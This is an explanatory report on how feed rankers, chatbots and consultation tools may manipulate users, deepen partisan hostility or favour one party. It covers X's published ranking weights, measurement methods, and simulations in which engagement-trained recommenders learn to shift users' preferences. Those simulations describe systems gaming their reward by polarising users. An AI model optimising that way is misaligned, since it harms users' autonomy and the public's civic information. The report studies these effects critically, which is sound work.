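# Manipulation, polarisation and partisan capture in AI systems that select civic information

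## What these systems do and what can go wrong

Software selects much of the political information that people see online from a far larger supply. A social media app shows a user a few dozen posts out of thousands. A chatbot answers a question about a tax proposal in four paragraphs and leaves out the rest. A city that has received ten thousand comments on a road scheme may give its officials a two-page summary. The builders of such a service have to decide what makes a selection good, and they mostly choose something they can measure, such as clicks, replies or a user's thumbs-up. Critics of that choice fear that a service may manipulate its users, make supporters of rival parties dislike each other more, or come to favour one party.

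### Feeds, chatbots and consultation tools

The software behind a feed, called a recommender system, selects and orders items such as posts or videos for each user. Most platforms tune theirs to engagement, meaning user actions the platform can count, such as clicking, replying, sharing and watching. An algorithmic feed chooses and orders posts by predicted response. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

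Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers with a language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage. Developers then adjust the model so that human raters, and sometimes users, approve of its answers. A search assistant also fetches web pages and composes its answer from them. The selection is harder to see than in a feed, because the user gets one answer and no list of what the assistant left out.

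Consultation tools carry the public's views to officials or to other citizens. In Polis, an open-source example, participants vote on one another's short statements and the software groups people who vote alike. Other tools use a language model to summarise thousands of comments. An official who reads only the summary cannot easily tell whether it has left out an objection.

Feeds have the fullest public documentation of the three, because X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed.

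### One post's way through a feed

Suppose a councillor posts a complaint about a new bus lane and a resident opens X ten minutes later. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes the stages that follow. Many of the figures here come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through whose author read the August 2026 version of the code with the help of AI.

The system first gathers candidate posts using two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the resident follows, and Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. One neural network turns her past activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and Phoenix retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. Together, the two components produce a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, and posts that come from accounts she has blocked or contain words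 she has muted. Later steps cannot restore the councillor's post if it is dropped at this stage.

Next, a ranking model estimates how likely the resident is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. JOPR counts about sixty outputs in the August code, including how many seconds she will spend looking at the post. The model learned to make these estimates from users' past actions.

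The system then turns the estimates into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions

The probabilities come from data, but X's staff choose the weights. They give positive weights to actions they want and negative weights to signs of dislike, so the weights reflect the company's idea of a good feed.

The system then adjusts the summed scores. By JOPR's reading, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts that the resident does not follow keep 75%. The system also spaces out similar posts and may move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place. It takes the top 50 posts, checks them for spam, violence and other grounds for removal, and shows 35. The check is stricter for posts from accounts she does not follow.

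Facebook (2021) described a News Feed design similar to X's, in which several models each predict a different action and the company combines the predictions based on surveys about which actions people find meaningful.

### What a heavy weight on replies does

In an invented example, one post announces that the town library has reopened, and another calls the voters of a rival party traitors. A like has a weight of 1 and a repost has a weight of 2, and we compare two possible weights for a reply.

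| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library reopens | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| "Traitors" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The resident is five times as likely to like the library post, and that post ranks higher when replies have a weight of 1. Once the weight passes about 2.3, the enraging post ranks higher, and at 10 it scores more than twice as high as the library post. The score counts a thank-you, a question about opening hours and a threat equally as replies. An engineer who raised the weight to encourage conversation could therefore promote the enraging post.

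These invented weights are in the same proportion as those X published in August 2026 (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply). At X's values, the library post scores 0.17 and the "traitors" post 0.44. But X's formula also has large negative weights, including −43.2 for pressing the "not interested" button. The "traitors" post therefore loses its lead if the resident is 0.6 percentage points more likely to press the button on it than on the library post. People who hate a post lower its score if they press the button but raise it if they reply, so a heavy weight on replies gives the most help to posts whose opponents argue back.

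### What X has published

Twitter first released ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the formula the most important part and noted that it was missing from the code. Twitter kept the weights outside the code because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately.

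The first public version of the recommendation algorithm used by Twitter (now X) counted a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered 75 times as much, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon replaced these weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 13.5 for a reply. Elon Musk, the owner, had promised to keep the public version current, but X did not do so, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

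In January 2026 Musk promised a new release of X's algorithm code and an update every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the code appeared on 20 January. The notes of 15 May still gave the formula without numbers. X published the working weights on 13 August, and Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) explains them for Russian readers. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from some time after 24 November 2026, is the best record of later changes, though Mick reads each release with the help of a chatbot and does not speak for X. The helloai blog post *X just open-sourced its algorithm again* gives the 2023 figure for reports.

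| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 27, then 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Reply to an original post, where author and viewer follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
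| Reporting the post | about −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Source | CSMaP, Landian News, helloai | Antipov, JOPR | Mick |

A dash marks a value that the sources do not give. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter within the sum, and the weight of an ordinary reply fell from 54 times that of a like to 27 times and then to 10 times. The effect of replies on the feed depends on both the weights and the prediction model whose outputs they multiply. The 2023 weights were used with a different model, so the drop does not necessarily mean that replies now matter a fifth as much.

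People also misread the weights as points per click. After the August release, some claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). According to Antipov, X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this, explaining that each weight is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will take the action, and that the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. So on average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

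X seems to have noticed the incentive to fish for replies. Mick found labels for posts that push people to reply, and X's description of a rule that gives these posts no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in use, because one switch is missing from the public code. By Mick's reading, X also keeps posts it has labelled as insulting people out of the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. Either rule might stop the "traitors" post if the classifier catches it, but it isn't obvious that either would stop a post that is merely infuriating.

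Outsiders can examine only part of how X's feed works. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the configuration of a feed from the trained model and from the loop in which users and ranking react to each other. The configuration of X's feed is now largely public. The August release includes the code that trains Phoenix, but with synthetic data, so nobody outside X can replay what a real user saw. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July that third parties would verify that the running system matches the public code. Outside specialists reviewed the code before its August release, but this is a weaker check because it doesn't show what runs on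 X's servers.

### Manipulation, hostility and capture

Manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by means the person has not accepted and would object to if they understood them. It depends on the means used, not the size of the effect, so a speaker who persuades a whole hall by open argument has manipulated nobody. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed them. Not every preference shift is manipulation, since people discover jazz through recommendations and are glad they did. Some writers also require intent, but a definition without it suits ranking software better, because a user may have the same complaint whether or not an engineer planned the result.

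Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own. It differs from disagreement on policy. Neighbours can argue about immigration for years and stay on good terms, and people who agree on most laws may still loathe each other for supporting different parties.

This report uses "partisan capture", which is not an established term, to mean any case in which a service's output comes to favour one party or faction through optimisation or the actions of its owner, a government or organised outsiders. "Partisan skew" means only a measured difference in how a service treats content or users of different parties, whatever its cause. Skew can occur without capture. For example, a chronological feed will show more posts from one party's politicians if they post three times as often as their rivals.

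Manipulation, polarisation and partisan capture can each occur without the others. A video app's model might learn that a man who cannot sleep will watch crime clips to the end. After a month of them, he believes that his quiet town is dangerous, and he would be angry to learn why. The app has manipulated him, but no party gains. Mutual dislike can grow without manipulation or partisan advantage if equal numbers of users from both parties knowingly subscribe to a feed of insults about the other side, with its method explained on the label. A search assistant can favour one party without deceiving anyone or stirring up hatred if its owner announces that it will present that party's programme in the best light and it is courteous to the other party's voters. A remedy for one of these harms may leave the others untouched. For example, softening the insults in a feed does not stop an owner from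 favouring one party.

Disagreement is not in itself a harm. Elections presuppose it, and a consultation would have little need for a tool if everyone agreed. People sometimes become more certain of their own view after reading a good argument from the other side, but this does not mean the service that showed it to them has failed. A feed that quietly moved everyone towards the same opinion would fit the definition of manipulation better than one that left them arguing. Anger is harder to classify because some of it is justified. The objection to the "traitors" post is that the formula promotes it only for the replies it attracts, whether or not the anger is justified.

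### Three routes to capture

A feed can come to favour one party without anyone at the company intending it. X says in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and relies on the model to determine relevance. If one party's politicians write posts that draw more replies, the model predicts more replies to such posts and the system ranks them higher. Rivals then copy the style or lose readers, and the next round of training data contains more posts of this kind. A company can start this process with good intentions, as Facebook's 2018 change in favour of comments and conversation is often taken to show. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's feed now leans to the right in this way. It places the preference in the trained model and attributes it to the disproportionate share of reactions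 that populist and right-wing actors receive. The mechanism is plausible, but this is the institute's interpretation. If the lean is no longer in the source code, reading the code cannot confirm it, and somebody has to record what the feed shows.

There is better evidence for the milder claim that a ranking target with no political content still has a slant. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking by engagement favours short-term, individual values such as novelty and enjoyment. They let users of X set how much weight their own feeds should give to values such as caring or achievement, then compared the new order with X's. Over 188 feeds, the average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This result undercuts the idea that engagement simply gives people what they value, though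 it does not show that X's order is harmful, since almost any different criterion would reshuffle a feed. Unintended partisan drift becomes a choice once a company has measured the effect and left it in place.

Owners and governments can also deliberately change what a feed shows. The weights are constants in a configuration file, and whoever controls the file can change every user's feed by editing a number. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, although Narayanan warned that outsiders could not work out how much extra reach this produced. Labels can restrict posts more bluntly. Antipov found one for emergency use that keeps a post out of home feeds, and another, for "civic integrity", that can confine a post to its author's own page. Governments can also require filtering by law. JOPR describes a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations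 to comply with Brazil's rules for its 2026 elections. Such a filter is not partisan capture if it affects all parties evenly, but a government could use the same few lines of code to hide its rivals.

The remaining risk is that outsiders learn what a system rewards and supply it in bulk. According to comments in X's code, a person's report or block affects ranking only if the post appeared in their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should achieve little. JOPR cautions that such a campaign might still work through moderation or through the data that train the model. Campaigns can also use published weights to work out what to target. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges this risk but argues that platforms can detect gaming and make ranking more resistant to it. That takes engineers, and Twitter had just let many of its own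 go. Search assistants can be gamed through the web pages they retrieve, since anyone can publish one. A consultation tool may be the easiest target, because where a few hundred people take part, a party branch with a good mailing list can outnumber them in an evening.

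## How manipulation, polarisation and partisan skew are measured

Measuring any of these harms requires a comparison. For example, a feed raised hostility if hostility was higher than it would have been under some other feed. The measures are mostly simple subtractions or ratios, and most disputes are about which comparison to use.

### Random assignment, intention-to-treat and preregistration

People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who don't. They may be older, more interested in politics, or already unhappy with the platform, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effect of the feed from the effect of these differences. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference comes from the feed or from chance.

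Some participants in a randomised experiment will not stay with the feed they were assigned. Suppose a researcher assigns 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 400 switch back within a day. Those 400 probably had a reason, so analysing only the 600 who stayed would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. An intention-to-treat estimate keeps everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards. If the feed lowers a hostility score by 5 points among the 600 and has no effect on the other 400, the estimated reduction is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. This is the effect of assigning people to the feed, and it understates the effect of using the feed.

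The method needs an outcome for every participant, but people who abandon a study rarely fill in its last survey. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings over six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed their browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The one-week rule does little harm, because everyone saw an unaltered feed for at least the first fourteen days, so the new rankings cannot have caused anyone to leave in the first week. Later dropout is more worrying. The team found no sign that it differed between the groups, which helps, but different sorts of people could still have left each one.

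Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before seeing the results. A study with ten outcomes and five treatments allows fifty comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty, so two or three of the fifty should look significant by luck. Stray and colleagues had registered that they would pool all five rankings and compare them with the control group, so they did not pick their main result from the fifty afterwards. They also list their departures from the plan. For example, the plan left the exact formula for their polarisation index open, and a software fault made them replace one measure of engagement with another. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*,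 also registered their sample sizes, which they had calculated from a 70-person pilot to give a 95% chance of detecting changes of 2 to 2.5 points.

### The thermometer gap

Those points are degrees on a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual measure of affective polarisation is a subtraction:

gap = rating of own party − rating of the other party

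A voter who gives her own side 75 and the other side 30 has a gap of 45. When there are several rivals, researchers have to average the gaps. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, weight each rival by its number of supporters. If a voter rates a large rival 40 points below her own side and a rival a third that size 60 points below, her gap is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45. By their calculation, the average gap in the United States rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

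The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party has one main weakness as a measure, which is that it also shrinks when people cool towards their own party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found the gap shrinking in both ways. In its "Outgroup-Agree" condition, the gap fell by 6.1 points, mostly because participants rated the other party 5 points warmer. In "Ingroup-Disagree", it fell by 3.1 points, but 2.6 of those came from cooler feelings towards the participants' own party, so feelings towards the other party barely improved. For this reason, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, uses warmth towards the other party as its main measure and the gap as a check. That seems the better practice, although someone who has cooled towards all parties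 will then look more hostile to the other side.

### Standardised effects and "years of polarisation"

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide an effect by the spread of the answers:

standardised effect = (treated mean − control mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If the gap averages 47 in the treated group and 50 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 30, the effect is −3/30, or −0.1. A drawback is that the result depends on who is in the sample. Among committed partisans, whose answers are closer together, the standard deviation might be 15, and the same 3-point difference would give an effect of −0.2.

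A standardised effect also does not show which measures make up the scale. Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points. These figures measure different things, because the standardised index also includes how comfortable people are with having friends from each party.

Few readers have any feeling for 0.027 standard deviations, so researchers often convert an effect into time:

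years of polarisation = change in the gap / average yearly rise in the gap

In the United States, where the rise is about 0.6 points a year, 1.5 points equal two and a half years of change. This conversion gives a sense of scale, but it depends heavily on the period used. Boxell and colleagues put the American trend at 0.56 points a year overall, 0.28 before 2000 and 0.93 since, so 1.5 points equal more than five years at the older pace and about one and a half at the recent one. They also warn that a straight line is only a convenient summary, since it does not fit the path of any country they studied. In six of their twelve countries, including Britain and Germany, the line slopes downwards, so the conversion is meaningless there.

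The numerator can be a problem too. Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts for a week raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 points, which they equate with three years of change. Stray and colleagues call their 1.5 points similar, but that figure is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, and part of it came from people feeling less warm towards their own side. The conversion also omits the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval around the 2.11 points runs from 0.15 to 4.06, or from under three months to nearly six years at the same rate.

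The largest objection, I think most readers would agree on reflection, concerns time itself.

A historical rise of 2 points has lasted, but Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so they could not show whether any effect lasted longer. A change of 1.5 points is also less than 3% of the gap that Americans reported in 2020.

### Partisan skew in feeds

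Amplification compares how much people see of something under two feeds:

amplification = (views per million users of the algorithmic feed / views per million users of the comparison feed − 1) × 100%

If a party's posts get 300 views per million users under the algorithm and 200 under the comparison feed, their amplification is 50%. Skew is the difference in amplification between parties, so if the rival party's amplification is 20%, the skew is 30 percentage points. Because amplification is a ratio, it can be large even when the change in views is small. For example, an increase from 2 views to 6 is an amplification of 200%.

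Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, had an unusually good comparison feed because Twitter had kept a random 1% of its users on chronological order since 2016. They measured reach, the number of people who had a tweet on screen for at least half a second, rather than the number of views. Measured this way, a party's amplification can differ from that of its politicians, because someone who sees several of them counts only once towards the party's reach. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 200 people per million in the chronological feed, with no overlap, and 300 in the algorithmic feed, so each politician's amplification is 50%. If their audiences stay separate in the algorithmic feed, the party's reach grows from 400 to 600, also 50%. If 200 people see both politicians there, the party still reaches only 400 people and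 its amplification is 0%. The study's party and individual results did differ. The main right-wing party had the higher amplification in six of seven countries, but individual politicians' amplification had no significant link with their party.

The algorithm also affected the chronological group indirectly, because its members saw what users of the algorithmic feed had shared. This probably made the measured differences too small. The pattern of amplification for news outlets also depended on who had labelled them as left or right. Huszár and colleagues used two sets of ratings, which largely agreed about right-leaning outlets but disagreed about left-leaning ones, and each set gave a different pattern.

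Outside researchers cannot assign a platform's real users to different feeds, so many use automated test accounts that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares how often an author appears in the feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts on X with how often the same author appears for politically balanced ones. Its formula adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. An author who appears 5 times per 1,000 posts for left-leaning accounts and 2 times for balanced ones scores (6/3 − 1) × 100% = 100%. The score measures how far the feed adapts to a user's politics, so it would be 0% if X promoted one party's posts equally to everybody.

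Researchers can detect more of this with matched accounts. They set up two test accounts that differ only in the party whose content they follow or watch, then record what share of the content shown to each account favours its own party (co-partisan content) and what share favours the other (cross-partisan content).

co-partisan difference = co-partisan share for A's account − co-partisan share for B's account

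cross-partisan difference = cross-partisan share for A's account − cross-partisan share for B's account

If an account aligned with party A gets 70% co-partisan and 10% cross-partisan content, and one aligned with party B gets 60% and 20%, the differences are +10 points for co-partisan content and −10 for cross-partisan content, and both favour party A. The matching is the weak point, because two accounts can follow the same number of politicians and still have unequal supplies of posts available to them. A script that watches every video to the end also does not behave like a person.

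### Paired prompts for chatbots

Researchers compare a chatbot's answers with each other because it has no chronological version to compare them with. They ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as a speech for a higher minimum wage and a speech against it, and score both answers on the same scale for refusals, hedging or quality.

skew = average score for side A's requests − average score for side B's requests

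If a chatbot refuses 4 of 100 requests from one side and 12 of 100 matching requests from the other, the skew in refusals is 8 percentage points. Because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, researchers need many pairs of requests and several runs of each.

The method depends on how closely the two requests in each pair mirror each other. Requests to argue for and against a minimum wage make a fair pair because economists and voters disagree about it. But if courts and recounts have settled whether an election was stolen, an honest chatbot should respond differently to a request to argue that it was and a request to argue that it was not, even though the two may look just as symmetrical. The scoring can also be slanted, whether people or another language model do it.

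### Two partial measures of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to measure because its definition depends on what people would object to. One approach compares revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people click on or watch, with stated preferences, which people report when asked.

Suppose a user sees ten posts from each of two feeds. She clicks on four posts from the algorithmic feed and two from the chronological feed, so her clicks favour the algorithmic feed. A researcher then asks whether she wants more posts like each one, and scores yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. She answers yes to three algorithmic posts and no to five, an average of −0.2. For the chronological posts she answers yes to five and no to two, an average of +0.3. Her answers therefore favour the chronological feed by 0.5.

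*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used this scoring with 806 Twitter users. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. These standard deviations measure the spread of tweet ratings, so the 0.18 cannot be compared with an effect on people's attitudes to a party.

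Stated preferences are an imperfect measure of what people want, since some will ask for policy analysis because it sounds respectable. Ranking by stated preference also does not make a feed fairer by itself. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets this way, hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A gap between what users click on and what they say they want is not enough to establish manipulation, because it does not show that the feed changed anyone.

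Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to measure the change itself. They ask how much more a user values the items he chose than he would have done with the preferences he would have had under a comparison policy:

distance = sum over time of (value of chosen items under present preferences − value of the same items under comparison preferences)

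A man who cannot sleep watches crime clips for three weeks. He values the clips he chooses at 6, 7 and 8, but with the comparison preferences he would have valued them at 5, 4 and 3. The distance between the two sets of values is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. As comparison preferences, Carroll and colleagues use either his initial preferences or those he would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. Using his initial preferences flags every change, including a welcome one such as a new taste for jazz.

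Researchers cannot observe either set of preferences, so they infer them from choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. For a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement, the true distance from initial preferences was about 7.6, and the estimate was 4.3. By these estimates, this recommender still ranked worse than a version with a penalty on preference shifts. That may be enough for an engineer choosing between two designs, but it is far from proof that a real platform has manipulated someone.

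### The dispute over a neutral baseline

People who reject a finding of partisan skew often accept the counts but dispute the baseline used to judge them. In an invented example, party A's politicians publish 300 posts a day and party B's publish 100. Fact-checkers find false claims in 120 of A's posts and 10 of B's. A resident follows accounts that published 20 of A's posts and 30 of B's. Her algorithmic feed shows 60 party posts, 36 of them (60%) from A.

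| Baseline | A's share under the baseline | Skew of a feed that gives A 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | 40% | 20 points towards A |
| Equal treatment of parties | 50% | 10 points towards A |
| Proportion to available posts | 75% | 15 points towards B |
| Proportion to posts without false claims | 67% | 7 points towards B |

Chronological order is practical because a platform can run it and assign people to it at random. It also respects users' choices of whom to follow. But it rewards politicians who post all day, and Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm still influences a chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and writers learn to produce what it promotes.

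Supporters of equal treatment argue that a party should not get more exposure by employing more people to post. They then have to decide which parties qualify, since few people would give half the feed to a party with 2% of the vote. Allocating exposure in proportion to the content available from each party avoids that decision, but a party can quickly increase its supply with volunteers or automated accounts. Allocating it in proportion to votes would be harder to manipulate but would favour whoever won the last election.

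Supporters of accuracy as a standard argue that a source of civic information should put telling its users the truth ahead of balance between the parties. On this view, if one party makes more false claims, its smaller reach is not evidence of bias. Opponents reply that somebody has to judge what is accurate and may do so unfairly. Accuracy is also a limited standard, because much of politics consists of promises and values that fact-checkers cannot mark true or false.

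Part of the dispute comes from confusing two questions. The first is what a ranking system changed. Chronological order with random assignment is a good baseline for measuring that, even if it is a poor model of fairness. The second is how much of the feed each party ought to have, which is a political question that no experiment can answer. Researchers can still report a result against several baselines. The invented feed favours A or B depending on the baseline, but a feed that gave A 90% would favour A against all four, and its owner would find that result much harder to dismiss.

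## Formal models of why optimisation can lead to manipulation

A recommender system can get more clicks by finding posts that suit a user, or by changing the user so that the available posts suit them. In formal models, whether changing the user is an effective strategy depends heavily on how many future clicks count towards the system's target.

Most of these models use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. In a feed, each step is one recommendation and the reward is usually a click. The horizon is the number of steps that count towards the total. A system with a horizon of one is called myopic because only the response to the current item counts. In this literature, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward, whether or not the system has wishes or awareness.

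### A three-step example

Suppose a feed can show two kinds of item. A moderate item gets 0.5 expected clicks every time. The first partisan item gets 0.4, but it shifts the user's taste, so each later partisan item gets 0.8.

| Horizon | Moderate items only | Partisan items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 steps | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 steps | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 steps | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A myopic system shows the moderate item because it gets 0.1 more clicks at the first step. Over three steps, however, the partisan path gets 2.0 clicks and the moderate path gets 1.5, because the partisan path gets 0.3 more at each of the next two steps. A system can learn to choose the partisan path without being told to make the user more partisan and without any concept of partisanship, as long as clicks rise after this sequence of items in its data.

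A one-off penalty of more than 0.5 for shifting the user reverses the choice over three steps. The partisan path's advantage grows by 0.3 with every further step, so over ten steps the penalty would have to exceed 2.6. A penalty of 0.3 for every step the user spends in the shifted state works over any number of steps, but the designers then need to know how much the shift is worth.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their theorem concerns a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original set after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every reward-maximising policy changes the user's preferences. The example meets this condition, since 0.8 is more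 than 0.5. The theorem doesn't establish how easily real people's preferences change, and it also applies to changes they welcome.

### Simulations of recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, model the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Arrows run from a recommendation to the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly, then from those opinions to later clicks, and from clicks to reward. Under the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), such a chain creates an incentive if changing the user's opinions separately from everything else the system affects would change the system's reward. The three-step example meets this test because a partisan item earns 0.8 from a shifted user and 0.4 from an unshifted one.

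Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean influencing users' opinions in order to collect more reward later. They call it "learnable" if recommendations can affect later reward by changing opinions, and if using this effect would raise reward. A system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. This definition needs no evidence of intent, but a world without that effect can only be simulated.

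Their simulated recommender shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers took this rule, in simplified form, from work by Christopher Bail and colleagues on people who saw opposing views on social media.

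For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses indicated which side they were on. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and for the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom opposing articles could not polarise, got mostly centrist articles. The system followed the same pattern with invented users who had not been part of the training.

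A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. If the strongly left-wing user's tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If eight of the 30 recommendations are right-wing articles, those eight get only 0.8 clicks, so the other 22 must get more than 11.2 to beat that total. They do so if the user's chance of clicking rises above about 51%, well below the limit of 75%.

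Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had earned the most clicks. It collected similar rewards, though its random phase will have polarised some users by chance. The researchers find this worrying because training kept converging on the tampering policy even though a less harmful one was available. The result is also mildly encouraging, because a platform in this position could stop tampering and lose little reward. The study's weakest point is that the researchers wrote the polarisation rule into the simulation. The study shows that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit users who follow that rule, but real users may not follow it.

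In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues instead assumed that users drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, given what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drove a whole group of users towards one such set of preferences. One trained only for immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less far.

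The table shows how much users would value the items they chose, by their current preferences and by the two sets of comparison preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty on shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-run recommender ended up choosing items they would have found worthless under their initial preferences. The penalised version did much better on this measure, as expected, since the researchers trained it on the sum of the three columns. Its value under current preferences, the measure closest to ordinary engagement, was 30% lower than the unpenalised version's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but I doubt many platforms would agree.

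More usefully for designers, the researchers also trained a penalised recommender using only the kind of data that platforms hold about real users. They first trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users were shown and what they chose, then trained the recommender on that model. It scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures, close to the version trained directly on the simulated users. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the environment so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive.

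### Which preferences should count

Penalising shifts in a user's preferences requires deciding which version of the user the system should satisfy. To address this question, Carroll and colleagues (2024) model a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and let that function change in response to what the system does.

In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy content and would rate the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if its horizon is at least three steps. The original Bob would be appalled by this and the converted Bob would defend it, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences. It is impossible to tell from the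 ratings alone which Bob is right, since the same ratings could describe a man who dreads physiotherapy and later values it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings by the person at each moment | Changing the person pays if later ratings rise enough |
| Final reward | Ratings of every step by the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
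| Initial reward | Ratings of every step by the person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, with no change to the natural course of preferences | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
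| Myopic reward | The rating of the current step | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
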